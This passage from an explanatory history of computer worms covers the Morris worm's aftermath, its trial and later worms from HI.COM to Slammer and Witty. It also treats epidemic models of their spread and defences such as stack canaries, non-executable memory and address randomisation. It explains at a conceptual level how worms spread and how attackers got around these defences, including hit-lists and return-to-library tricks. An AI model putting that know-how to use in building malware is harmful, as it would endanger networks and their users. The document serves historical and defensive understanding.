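Little in the worm's code supports the popular explanation, which Toohey repeats, that Morris wanted to count the computers on the internet. The worm kept no tally and sent back no list of machines. Its only possible way to report back was the faulty routine for sending a byte to Berkeley. Spafford pointed out that a program there could have recorded which machine each byte came from, so Morris could have estimated the total from a sample. But counting doesn't require guessing passwords or hiding from administrators, and Mark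 Lottor was already counting the internet's computers without breaking into any of them.

According to the Second Circuit, Morris instead wanted to show that security on computer networks was inadequate by exploiting defects he had found. This fits the design much better, since the worm used four ways in. But a demonstration has to be noticed, and Morris built the worm to go unnoticed, released it from another university and left no message in it. He might have planned to reveal it later. The judges were summarising the background to an appeal that didn't depend on his motive, so their account of it is good evidence, but they didn't have to test it.

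Cornell's own commission was less sure that Morris had a goal. The provost, Robert Barker, had appointed it under M. Stuart Lynn, the university's vice president for information technologies, and it reported in April 1989. The commission thought the worm might be "the unfocused intellectual meanderings of a hacker completely absorbed with his creation". It concluded that Morris probably meant the worm to spread widely and probably did not mean it to destroy data, and it found no evidence that he wanted it to multiply out of control. The commission did not interview its two best witnesses. Morris declined on his lawyer's advice, and the members could not reach Paul Graham, a friend at Harvard who had emailed Morris on 26 October to ask, "Any news on the brilliant project?"

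The commission was firmer about Morris's responsibility. It found that he had worked alone, broken his department's rules and made only minimal efforts to stop the worm. It called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences". It also rejected some people's view that he deserved credit for drawing attention to weak security, saying that nobody excuses burglary because it makes householders more careful. It was more lenient about his failure to report the flaws beforehand, because universities and suppliers disagreed about whether reporting a flaw helped defenders or intruders, and nobody had given him clear guidance.

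Morris could settle the question, but according to PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony*, he seems not to have spoken publicly about the worm since his trial.

### CERT and the GAO report

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency, brought together more than 75 researchers and officials to review the attack. They agreed on 11 recommendations, including a coordination centre, a response team, training for system operators, and a bank of telephone lines that could broadcast fixes if the network failed. They also wanted a way to check where a patch came from, because administrators had installed code from strangers during the attack. According to the proceedings, an "old boy network" of computer scientists had stopped the worm with little help from government staff. Eichin and Rochlis, who attended for MIT, thought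 some of the advice was "motherhood and apple-pie", impossible to object to but unlikely to work.

A Pentagon team met on 14 November and came to much the same view. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) credits "the extraordinary efforts of a few talented people", along with the nature of the worm, for averting a catastrophe. The report also proposes a national centre staffed day and night.

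The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had built the ARPANET, had a prototype under way by then. In mid-November it founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT's coordination centre had five staff, and more than 100 specialists elsewhere agreed to be on call. Its job was to coordinate emergency responses, collect and share information about vulnerabilities and fixes, and encourage sites to improve their security beforehand. It could recommend a patch but could not require anyone to install it. The Department of Energy began setting up a similar centre at Livermore in February 1989.

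In a report dated 12 June 1989, GAO blamed the worm's spread and the muddled response on three weaknesses: nobody was in charge of security across the internet, some sites neglected it, and suppliers and sites were slow to issue and install fixes. In November and December 1988, intruders had broken into Livermore and the Mitre Corporation through a flaw in a file-transfer program, although Berkeley had sent out a patch in October. The supplier of some of Livermore's computers had not yet provided a fix. Mitre had the patch but had overlooked the machine that the intruders found.

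GAO made one recommendation, that the President's Science Advisor coordinate a group of the federal agencies that paid for the research networks. The group would set security policy for the whole internet, support the new response centres and involve users and software suppliers. GAO also wanted the group to become part of the management of the National Research Network, the faster network the government was planning as the internet's successor.

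### The trial and appeal

GAO also doubted that prosecutors could easily convict the author of such a program. No federal law dealt specifically with viruses or worms, and prosecutors had not yet tested the closest one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, in such a case. The Act did not define "access", so it was unclear whether a program that arrived by email, a permitted route, had gained access without authorisation. It was also unclear whether merely slowing a computer down counted as preventing its use.

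The government charged Morris under the Act anyway, and a jury in Syracuse, New York, found him guilty in early 1990. The provision covered anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents authorised use, causing losses of at least $1,000 in a year. "Federal interest" computers included government and bank computers, and any computer used in an offence that involved machines in more than one state.

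On appeal, Morris mainly argued that the word "intentionally" in the law applied to causing harm as well as to gaining access to the computers, so the government had to prove he meant to cause the harm. The government said it had to prove only that he meant to gain access.

The Second Circuit agreed with the government in March 1991. It found the law's wording and punctuation ambiguous, so it looked at how Congress had changed it. The 1984 version used "knowingly" twice, once for the access and once for the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally" and put that word only before the access. Some evidence supported Morris, including a Senate report that described the provision as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, but the judges gave more weight to the change in the text. Under their reading, Morris's expectation that the worm would be harmless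 was no defence.

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorisation, because his accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley allowed him to send mail to other computers and make finger enquiries. The court answered that he had not used either service for anything like its intended purpose. He had used holes in them to enter computers where he had no account, and the worm had guessed passwords to get into others.

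The trial judge had sentenced Morris in May 1990 to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision. The sentence fell outside the federal guidelines, as Spafford noted in *Re: Internet Worm* (1994). The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal, and by 1994 Morris was back at Harvard, working on a doctorate.

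## What did the worms of the next sixteen years do?

Two more worms appeared within a year of Morris's, both on DECnet, a network of computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation. They did little damage, and the decade after them was fairly quiet. Large outbreaks returned in 1999 with programs that spread by email when somebody opened an attachment. From 2001 the biggest worms spread without any human action, and in January 2003 one infected most of the computers vulnerable to it within ten minutes.

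### Two worms on DECnet

On 22 December 1988, seven weeks after the Morris worm, somebody released a worm called HI.COM from a university computer in Switzerland. *The "Father Christmas Worm"* (Green and Sisson, 1989) describes NASA's investigation. The agency's science network was part of a worldwide DECnet of about 12,000 computers. Each copy of the worm picked addresses at random, sent its file to any machine that answered, and then tried to get the machine to run it. The worm could use either TASK Object 0, a facility that ran commands from other computers, or an account whose name and password were both DECNET. At midnight on Christmas Eve, each copy was due to mail every user a greeting from "Father Christmas" and stop.

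About 6,000 computers received the file, but fewer than 2 per cent of them ran it in the first eight hours, partly because sites that followed NASA's security guidelines had already turned TASK Object 0 off. John McMahon, a NASA system manager, noticed the worm within about ten minutes, and administrators had almost stopped it by the end of the next day. A scheduled upgrade also helped by chance, cutting the Swiss university off from the rest of DECnet eleven hours after the release. The worm carried on inside the university, where it ran on 46 of 610 machines. It did very little harm, but it showed that a scare changes habits only briefly. Several days later, more than three-quarters of the 79 machines known to have run the worm still had TASK Object 0 open.

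The WANK worm ("Worms Against Nuclear Killers") reached NASA's network in October 1989. According to CERT/CC (1989), the coordination centre that DARPA had founded after the Morris worm, it got in through accounts that had no password or used the account name as the password. It displayed an anti-nuclear banner, pretended to delete users' files, and pestered people on other machines with calls through a chat program. It also tried to set a known password on a maintenance account and give that account full privileges, so removing the worm did not necessarily keep its author out.

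*Tools available to check the spread of the "WANK" Worm* (1989), from CIAC, the Department of Energy's response centre, reported that the WANK worm had infected 60 to 70 systems after four days. A modified version had attacked more than 60 sites by 30 October. CIAC's *Information about a new version of the "WANK" worm* (1989) explains that this version changed the password of every account it entered.

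Kevin Oberman of Lawrence Livermore blocked the original WANK worm with the trick Morris had feared. A new copy of WANK quit if it found a running process whose name began with "NETW_", so Oberman wrote a program of a few lines that ran under the name NETW_BLOCK and did nothing else. Unlike Morris, WANK's author had not guarded against this, though the modified version used a different process name.

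### Melissa and ILOVEYOU

In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002) give a short history of worms that spread without human help. They list none between WANK and January 2001, when a worm called Ramen attacked Linux machines. The list is probably incomplete, but they judged that no worm in those years had spread very far. Mass outbreaks returned with programs that relied on people to spread them, as the Christmas Tree program had in 1987.

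Melissa appeared on 26 March 1999, after David L. Smith, of New Jersey, posted a Word document to a sex newsgroup, promising that it contained passwords for adult websites. When someone opened it, a small program inside the document infected Word, so that new documents carried the program too. If the machine used Microsoft's Outlook for mail, Melissa also sent an infected document to the first 50 addresses in the user's address book, with a message that began "Here is that document you asked for". Melissa was therefore both a virus and a worm. The outbreak could keep growing as long as more than one recipient in 50, on average, opened the document on a machine with Word and Outlook.

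By 1999, Windows, email attachments and Outlook provided the machines, delivery method and address lists that Ross Patterson had found missing from the internet in 1987.

CERT had reports that Melissa had affected more than 100,000 machines at over 300 organisations (GAO, 1999). Copies of it overloaded mail servers, and some organisations shut their networks down. Rhodes told Congress in *The Melissa Computer Virus Demonstrates Urgent Need for Stronger Protection* (1999) that it had reportedly done no permanent damage to systems. Smith, its creator, accepted a damage figure of more than $80 million in his plea agreement (U.S. Department of Justice, *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison*, 2002). That figure had better support than most estimates of what worms cost, although it was agreed in a plea bargain rather than measured.

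ILOVEYOU followed on 4 May 2000, arriving as an email attachment that looked like a love letter, usually from someone the recipient knew. Opening it ran a program that mailed copies to every entry in the recipient's Outlook address books. It could also spread through shared folders and chat channels. CERT/CC had reports of more than 300,000 affected systems by 2 p.m. Eastern time on the first day, and of more than 500,000 at over 650 sites four days later (CERT/CC, *CERT Advisory CA-2000-04 Love Letter Worm*, 2000).

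Unlike Melissa, ILOVEYOU destroyed data. It overwrote certain types of file with copies of itself, which made the originals hard or impossible to recover. It affected most US federal agencies, and GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000) describes damaged files and countless staff hours spent restoring email. Many sites blocked messages with the subject line "ILOVEYOU", but other people soon released versions with different subject lines. GAO (2000) told Congress that one of these, with the subject line "VIRUS ALERT!!!", could reportedly overwrite files that Windows needed to run. The often-repeated damage figure of $1 billion goes back at least to Computerworld's *'Love' Bug Damage Could Hit US$1 Billion* (2000), published the day after the outbreak began, before anyone could have added up the losses.

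Both programs could move only as fast as people opened their mail.

### Code Red and Nimda

Code Red removed that limit. It attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server, through a buffer overflow that Microsoft had patched a few weeks earlier. The first version appeared in mid-July 2001 and spread slowly because of a mistake. Every copy started its random number generator from the same values, so they all worked through the same lists of addresses and kept trying machines that others had already infected. On 19 July somebody released a nearly identical version that varied the starting value. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, with a peak rate of over 2,000 a minute.

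Code Red replaced some websites' front pages with the words "Hacked by Chinese", though nobody has linked it to Chinese hackers. Its probes also crashed some routers and printers that it could not infect. The copies stopped spreading at midnight UTC because they were programmed to spend the 20th to the 28th of each month flooding the White House website with traffic. Moore and colleagues cite a consultancy's estimate that the worm and its successors cost $2.6 billion, a figure as hard to check as the totals for 1988.

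Many of the infected machines were ordinary office computers. The number active rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, as workers switched their computers off. These users probably did not know that their computers were running a web server.

The worm lived only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it, but the machine could be reinfected within minutes. Some machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch. From 24 July, Moore and colleagues tested a random 10,000 of the originally infected addresses each day. The patched share rose by about 1.5 per cent a day until the end of the month, despite heavy news coverage. When the worm began spreading again on 1 August, the share rose from 32 to 64 per cent.

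Code Red II, released on 4 August, used the same flaw but shared no code with the original. According to *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002), the worm sent only one probe in eight to a completely random address. The others went to addresses that began with the same numbers as the infected machine's own, which were more likely to belong to similar machines nearby. Once a single copy got past an organisation's firewall, it could spread quickly inside. The worm also left a back door that gave anyone full control of the machine.

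Nimda, which appeared on 18 September 2001, used that back door as one of at least five ways to spread. It also attacked IIS directly, mailed itself as an attachment, copied itself into shared folders, and added code to websites to infect visitors through their browsers. Some of these routes needed a person to do something, and others did not. Most firewalls let email through and relied on the mail server to remove known malware, but in the first hours of an outbreak the server could not yet detect the new worm. Nimda could therefore enter an office by email and then spread inside it without anyone's help.

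At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Nimda's probes rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour. Over the following months, the laboratory recorded attacks from 63,000 machines infected with Nimda, 139,000 with Code Red and 125,000 with Code Red II. The Nimda figure is probably low, because it covers only the worm's attacks on web servers.

### How a network telescope counts infections

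Nobody could count the Morris worm's victims. By 2001, researchers had the network telescope, a large block of internet addresses that no computer uses. Nobody has a reason to send anything to those addresses, so the traffic that arrives comes mostly from programs trying addresses at random. Researchers can therefore use the telescope to detect worms that scan this way.

The main telescope for Code Red covered one in every 256 internet addresses. Moore and colleagues observed about 11 probes a second from each infected machine, so a typical one would hit the telescope about every 23 seconds. They counted a sender as infected once it had probed at least two unused addresses, to exclude stray packets from other attacks that used forged sender addresses.

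This method counts addresses, and an address is not always one machine. Many internet providers gave a customer a new address for each connection, so one infected computer could be counted many times. Between 2 and 16 August the telescope recorded two million infected addresses, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. The count can also be too low, because infected machines in an office that shares one address count as one. The researchers concluded that address counts are unreliable over periods longer than 24 hours. The figure of 359,000 covers a single day, and it is much better supported than the 6,000 usually given for 1988.

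### The epidemic model

The spread of a worm like Code Red follows much the same mathematics as the spread of a disease. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and I the number infected at time t. At the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected, each infected machine infects b others per hour. Later, a share I/N of its hits land on machines that already have the worm, so the rate falls to b(1 - I/N). Meanwhile, owners clean a fraction g of the infected machines per hour. Together these give

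dI/dt = bI(1 - I/N) - gI

Early in an outbreak I/N is close to zero, and the equation reduces to dI/dt = (b - g)I. Its solution is exponential growth, I(t) = I(0)e^((b - g)t). The number of infected machines has doubled when e^((b - g)t) = 2, so

doubling time = ln 2/(b - g), or about 0.69/(b - g)

The worm grows only if b is greater than g. An infection lasts 1/g hours on average, so at the start each infected machine infects about b/g others before somebody cleans it. If b/g is below one, the outbreak dies out.

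If b is greater than g, growth stops when b(1 - I/N) = g, so I = N(1 - g/b). A worm that spreads twice as fast as people clean it would therefore level off at half the vulnerable machines. This assumes that a cleaned machine can catch the worm again, as it could after a restart removed Code Red. A patch instead removes the machine from N.

Patching also slows the worm down. The internet of the time had 2³² possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. If each infected machine tries s random addresses per second, then

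b = sN/2³² per second

If owners patch half the vulnerable machines, b halves and the doubling time at least doubles.

Staniford and colleagues fitted the model to Code Red without the cleaning term, which is reasonable for an outbreak that lasted less than a day. They found b = 1.8 per hour, so the number of infected machines doubled every 23 minutes. Starting from one machine at 10:00 UTC, when the new version was first seen, the model reaches half of the 359,000 infections at about 17:05, and the midpoint of their fitted curve is at 16:54.

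For the second outbreak, on 1 August, they found b = 0.7 and inferred that owners had fixed more than half the machines. The direct evidence suggests that owners had fixed fewer. Only 32 per cent of the machines in the daily survey had the patch just before the worm returned, and the worm still reached about 275,000 addresses on the first day. The model describes the shape of an outbreak well but gives a rougher estimate of how many machines people have patched.

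### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database program SQL Server and in a smaller version of it. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, a first report by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), gives a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second, during the first minute.

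Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer before it could attack. It ran about 100 attempts at once, but most were waiting at any given moment. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet sent by UDP, a protocol that needs no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Slides on the same research, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, put this at 280 a second on a slow connection and 28,000 on a fast one. The average early in the outbreak was about 4,000.

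Putting the scanning rates into the formula for b gives a rough check on the published speeds:

| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable machines, N | 359,000 | 75,000 |
| Random addresses tried per second, s | About 6 | About 4,000 |
| b from the formula | 1.8 per hour | 4.2 per minute |
| Doubling time from b | 23 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |

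The table uses the slides' scanning rate for Code Red. The telescope study's rate of 11 probes a second would give a doubling time under 13 minutes, which is too short to fit the observed curve. The published doubling time of 37 minutes looks too long, probably because of how the researchers converted their figures. They equate Slammer's 8.5-second doubling time with seven new infections per machine per minute. At that rate, 8.5 seconds is the average time between new infections by each machine, and the model's doubling time would be about 6 seconds. Estimates for Slammer therefore range from 6 to 10 seconds.

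At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one infected machine becomes 75,000 after about 16.2 doublings, or 2 minutes and 18 seconds. That ignores the slowdown as targets run out. With the full equation, which includes the slowdown, and no machines being cleaned, the worm reaches 90 per cent of the 75,000 after about 2 minutes and 45 seconds. The researchers found that it passed 90 per cent within 10 minutes.

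Most of the gap arose because Slammer's copies filled the connections they needed to spread, while the model assumes that b stays constant. At 4,000 scans a second each, 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million scans a second. The actual total peaked at about 55 million, less than a fifth of that, after roughly three minutes. Infected machines at the same site were competing for one connection, and some networks had failed under the load.

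Perfectly even random scanning at the peak rate would have reached 90 per cent of all addresses in another three minutes. Moore and colleagues allowed a little over ten minutes. Scans lost on congested networks may explain some of the difference, and imprecise measurement may explain the rest. A telescope shows when an infected machine first probes it, which can be some time after the infection, and the best of the Slammer telescopes stopped recording for a while after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. "Within 10 minutes" is therefore an upper limit, and most infections probably happened well before then.

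The total is a lower limit. In a fuller account, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, report 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. Their telescopes covered only one internet address in 16,384, which would have been enough to catch nearly every infected machine if the worm had scanned properly. But its author had made mistakes in the random number generator. It produced each address from the last by the rule

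x' = (214013x + c) mod 2³²

With a suitable c, the sequence passes through all 2³² addresses before it repeats. The author's errors made c always even, so each copy repeated a shorter loop of addresses that left out much of the internet. Copies whose loops missed the telescopes were never counted. Because copies started at different points, the worm as a whole could still reach every address.

Slammer carried no payload, but it knocked out database servers and cut off whole sites by filling their connections. It disabled some of Bank of America's cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and airlines cancelled flights. Administrators responded quickly by the standards of 1988. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the port that Slammer used, which was easy because little else important used it. The blocks relieved the congestion but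 prevented almost no infections, because nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could act in time.

### Faster worms and smaller targets

Staniford and colleagues had predicted worms of this speed in 2002, though some readers were sceptical at the time, as Bradner (2003) recalled after Slammer. Their paper also described a way to speed up a worm's early spread, which Slammer did not use. A worm that starts from one machine needs about 13 doublings to infect its first 10,000, and only five or six more to reach 359,000. An attacker could skip most of the slow start with a "hit-list", a prepared list of likely targets that the early copies divide among themselves. In a 2004 simulation by several of the same researchers, quoted in Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms*, a single-packet worm with a complete list of targets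 infected 95 per cent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds.

The large worms that followed were slower. Blaster, in August 2003, and Sasser, which appeared at the end of April 2004, exploited buffer overflows in services that ordinary Windows PCs ran by default, so they hit many home users. Both made machines restart repeatedly. Early estimates put Blaster's infections in the hundreds of thousands, but Microsoft later put the number at 8 million or more. Estimates for Sasser run from hundreds of thousands to more than a million. The British coastguard had to go back to paper maps when Sasser took down its computers. A German teenager wrote Sasser. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, note that individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, infecting anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems.

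Witty, in March 2004, was much smaller and more destructive. It attacked firewall products from Internet Security Systems about a day after the flaw became public, and infected some 12,000 machines in about 45 minutes. Between bursts of scanning, it wrote random data over parts of the disk until the machine crashed. Attackers had previously seen little point in a scanning worm for software on fewer than about 20,000 machines, because random probes would rarely find one. At Code Red's scanning rate, infections among 12,000 vulnerable machines would have taken more than 11 hours to double, long enough for people to respond. Witty spread faster because, like Slammer, it fitted into a single packet and did not have to wait for replies.

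## How long did it take to close the weaknesses the worm had used?

Code Red, Slammer, Blaster, Sasser and Witty all exploited buffer overflows, as the Morris worm had done in the finger server. Keith Bostic posted a repaired finger server about 29 hours after the Morris worm's first run, but many other C programs contained the same mistake, and a general defence took much longer.

The delay had two parts: the time to a fix, from the first public attack on a weakness to the first workable general defence, and the adoption lag, from then until most machines had the defence. The table measures the time to a fix from November 1988, although intruders had used some of the weaknesses earlier. The dates for general use are estimates based on when the main suppliers made each defence a standard feature.

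| Weakness | First warning | First workable defence | In general use | Time to a fix | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows on the stack | 1972 | 1997–98: non-executable stack, StackGuard | About 2004–07 | 9 years | 6 to 10 years |
| Trust between machines | 1985 | 1995: SSH | About 2000–02 | 7 years | 5 to 7 years |
| Readable password files | 1979 | By 1988: hidden password files | Late 1990s | None | About 10 years |
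| Services open to any caller | By 1988 | About 1990: firewalls | Offices in the late 1990s, home PCs from 2004 | About 2 years | 7 to 14 years or more |
| Sendmail's debug option | Not known | 3 November 1988: corrected patch | Not known | 18 hours | Not known |

### Early warnings about buffer overflows

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described an operating system that moved data between its own memory and a user's without properly checking the addresses. *Buffer Overflows and History* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008) reprints the passage, which says a user could overwrite part of the system with new code and "seize control of the machine". The attacker supplied a bad address instead of an overlong line, but the result was the same. In a Bugtraq message of December 1997, Crispin Cowan quotes Steve Bellovin's recollection of an overflow in the login program of a mid-1970s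 version of Unix, which stored its record of whether the user had logged in right next to an input buffer.

At least one operating system had largely avoided buffer overflows by then. Karger and Schell's *Thirty Years Later* (2002) found essentially none in the published security history of Multics, a shared system conceived in 1965. Its programmers used the language PL/I, in which every string has a maximum length and the compiled program cuts off anything longer. The hardware prevented data from being run as instructions. The stack also grew towards higher addresses, so an overflow wrote into unused memory instead of overwriting the return address.

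The table starts from the first defences that worked for ordinary C programs on ordinary machines, because sites in 1988 could not have moved all their software to Multics. If Multics counts as a defence, then one existed well before the first public attack, and the whole delay was in adopting it.

Buffer overflow attacks reached a much wider audience in 1996, when Aleph One's *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit* explained how to write one. In *StackGuard: A Historical Perspective*, Cowan recalls that people knew of buffer overflows before the article but seldom exploited them, and that attacks became rampant afterwards. The Shostack + Friends Blog credits the same article with prompting the defences. The dates fit both accounts, since the first two defences in the table followed within about two years of the article, while Anderson's warning had led to little in the 24 years before it.

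### Canaries, non-executable memory and random addresses

StackGuard is a change to the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. It adds a check to every function. When the function starts, it places a value called a canary between its buffers and its return address. Before using the return address, it checks the canary and stops the program if the value has changed. An overflow writes through memory in one continuous run, so it normally has to overwrite the canary to reach the return address.

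A canary check would have stopped the worm's finger attack, because the last 24 bytes of the worm's request would have changed the canary. The server would still have crashed, so an attacker could have kept it out of service.

An attacker who knows the canary can write the same value back during the overflow. One version of StackGuard therefore chooses the canary at random when the program starts. Another builds it from characters that stop C's usual text-copying routines, such as the line ending and the zero byte, so an attacker who includes them in the input cuts the overflow short.

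In *StackGuard*, Cowan, Pu and colleagues recompiled several vulnerable programs without changing their source code and attacked them with known exploits. All the attacks eventually failed, but the one on umount kept working until the researchers also recompiled the shared library that contained the flaw. The attack on SuperProbe overwrote a function pointer instead of the return address, and failed only because StackGuard had shifted the layout of the stack. In 1999 someone using the name Emsi found a way around the canary by changing a value below it on the stack. StackGuard's developers responded by combining the canary with the correct return address, so that the check covered both.

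According to Cowan, one intern wrote the prototype in a few days, using fewer than 100 lines of code. Microsoft added the same kind of check to its own compiler in 2003. The standard version of GCC, the free compiler StackGuard was based on, got one in 2006. Even then, a program had no protection until somebody recompiled it and its users installed the new version.

The other early defence, non-executable memory, stops a computer from running instructions in areas meant for data. In 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer released a change to Linux that did this for the stack. It would have stopped the worm's attack on finger, which ran code from a stack buffer. PC processors of the time could not mark a single page of memory as readable but not executable, so he used an older feature that divided memory into segments.

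Attackers could get around it by putting their code in the heap, another area of memory, which was still executable. If the system protected the heap too, they could skip injecting code and change the return address to point to code the program already had, such as a library routine that starts a shell.

Randomised memory layout makes that second method harder. Each time a program starts, the system places its stack, heap and libraries at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker does not know where to point the return address. PaX, a set of security changes to Linux, introduced the technique in 2001. Cowan dates Microsoft's version to 2004, but Windows did not get full randomisation until Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007.

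How much this slows a worm depends on how many positions are possible. If a buffer could start at any of 65,536 positions, 16 bytes apart, the Morris worm's 400 do-nothing instructions would cover 25 of them, so about one attempt in 2,600 would succeed. At those odds, Code Red's doubling time would have grown from 23 minutes to about six weeks. But a worm that attacked one server once a second would get in after about 44 minutes on average if the server restarted after every crash.

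Random addresses and non-executable memory depend on each other. With random addresses alone, an attacker can inject code after a long run of do-nothing instructions, and a jump to any part of the run will reach the code. If memory is non-executable but addresses are known, the attacker can use code that is already there. Using both defences blocks these attacks but not others. Web browsers, for example, turn parts of web pages into machine code while they run, and an attacker can write a page that makes the browser produce the attacker's instructions in executable memory.

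A more thorough defence is to check every access to every buffer. One experimental compiler did this for C, but programs ran 3 to 30 times slower. Cowan concluded that buffer overflows would continue until programmers moved to languages that prevent such errors. In 2012, *Memory Errors*, by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, still ranked memory errors among the three most dangerous kinds of software error.

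The C standard dropped gets, the function behind the flaw in finger, in 2011, 23 years after the worm. The date is a poor guide to when programs became safe. The C library of 1988 already had a safer function, fgets, which takes the size of the buffer and stops when it is full, and careful programmers had switched to it long before 2011. Dropping gets from the standard also didn't fix old programs that still used it, and the standard kept other functions that copy text without checking its length.

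### Trusted machines and passwords

Morris had warned about trust between machines in a Bell Laboratories report of February 1985, which showed how a computer could pose as one that a Berkeley Unix machine trusted. His worm did not need to do this, because it attacked from machines that really were on the trusted lists.

Tatu Ylönen wrote SSH at Helsinki University of Technology in 1995. It replaced rsh with encrypted connections. Each machine proves its identity with a secret key instead of its network address, and users log in with a password or a key of their own. A free version, OpenSSH, came out in late 1999 and soon became a standard part of most Unix-like systems. Kerberos, which MIT had made public in 1989, also removed the need to trust network addresses. But it depended on a central server that every machine trusted, so it suited a single organisation better than the whole internet.

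If a user keeps an SSH key without a password on machine A, so as to log in to machine B without typing one, anyone who takes over the account on A can also enter B. This is much the same risk as a .rhosts file. SSH also keeps a list of machines the user has visited, which can give a worm its next targets.

A defence against password guessing existed before the worm. Robert H. Morris and Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had reported in 1979 that most of the passwords they collected were easy to guess. Unix kept encrypted passwords in the same file as users' names and other details, which many ordinary programs needed to read. A "shadow" password file makes guessing harder by storing the encrypted passwords separately, where only the administrator's account can read them.

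AT&T's version of Unix had shadow files by 1988, and Berkeley's by 1990. Linux suppliers made them standard in the late 1990s. With a shadow file, a worm running as an ordinary user could have tested its guesses only by trying to log in, which is slower and leaves a record. Shadow files do not stop people from choosing weak passwords or using the same one on several machines. In 1989 the WANK worm got into accounts without a password file by trying the account name as the password.

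### Open services

A firewall controls which connections may pass between a site and the internet. Engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation and AT&T had described working firewalls by 1990. A firewall that let in only mail would have blocked the Morris worm's attacks through finger, rsh and rexec, but not the one through sendmail.

The same limit applied to later worms. A company that runs a public website has to let strangers reach its web server, so a firewall that only filters by service could not have kept Code Red out. In 2003 eWeek's *Sandbox Lessons* reported two new flaws in sendmail, both caused by the program's failure to check the length of part of a message. Firewalls left mail servers open to these attacks too.

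Turning off services that nobody uses avoids some of this exposure. Many of Code Red's victims did not know they were running a web server, so they had no reason to patch it or turn it off. eWeek criticised Microsoft for installing too much software by default, and in 2004 the company began turning on the Windows firewall by default.

### How long did owners have to install patches?

Microsoft had a patch ready before the outbreak of each large worm that exploited a Windows flaw between 2001 and 2004. A patch was also available before Slapper, which attacked Linux web servers through the encryption software OpenSSL.

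| Worm | Patch published | Worm appeared | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, fast version | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 days |
| Slapper | 30 July 2002 | 13 September 2002 | 45 days |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 days |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days |
| Sasser | 13 April 2004 | 30 April 2004 | 17 days |

Except with Slammer, owners had between two and seven weeks to close the weaknesses before the worms struck. Records of intrusions in the 1990s suggest that many would not have done so even with much more time.

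In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) used reports to CERT from 1996 to 1999 to track the three flaws with the most recorded incidents. They noted when each flaw became public, when a fix was available, and when somebody released a script that let unskilled attackers exploit it. They counted an incident only if the report clearly showed that an attacker had got in through that flaw.

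One of the flaws was in phf, a program that let visitors to a website search a directory of people. It ran a command containing the visitor's text but failed to remove line breaks, so an attacker could add a second command on a new line. Jennifer Myers published the flaw on 5 February 1996, and advisories explaining the fix followed within weeks. A script for exploiting the flaw appeared in June. Reported intrusions rose sharply in August and continued until November 1998, more than two and a half years after Myers published the flaw.

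The other two flaws were buffer overflows. One was in a University of Washington program for reading mail over a network. For a year or more, attackers exploited it and a similar flaw found later. The other was in BIND, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. Intrusions through BIND lasted about six months, perhaps because its operators paid closer attention to such an important service.

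Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that attack scripts did more to cause widespread intrusions than publishing a flaw alone did, and that timely patching could have prevented almost all reported intrusions. Their data support the second conclusion better than the first, because somebody must find a flaw before a script can exploit it, and publication makes finding it easier. A fall in reports does not prove that owners had patched, because many victims never reported intrusions and attackers moved on to newer flaws.

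Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, found that reports for all three flaws followed the same formula:

C = I + S√M

Here C is the total number of reported incidents, M is the time since exploitation began, and I and S are constants fitted to each flaw. The rate of new reports is the derivative, S/(2√M), so it is half as high after four months as after one. It keeps falling but never reaches zero, which fits the long tail of intrusions through phf.

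### Two waves of patching

In *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) measured patching directly. On 30 July 2002, OpenSSL's developers announced a buffer overflow that could let an attacker take over a web server, and released a fix the same day. Rescorla had advance warning, so he could start testing servers within hours of the announcement.

Rescorla searched Google for 10,000 random dictionary words to find secure websites, and kept those whose servers reported that they used OpenSSL. He removed the servers of two administrators who complained, which left 891. Twice a day he sent each server a value one byte too long for its buffer, which a repaired server would reject. On a vulnerable server, the extra byte overwrote a number that the server was about to replace anyway, so the connection continued normally and he knew the flaw was still there.

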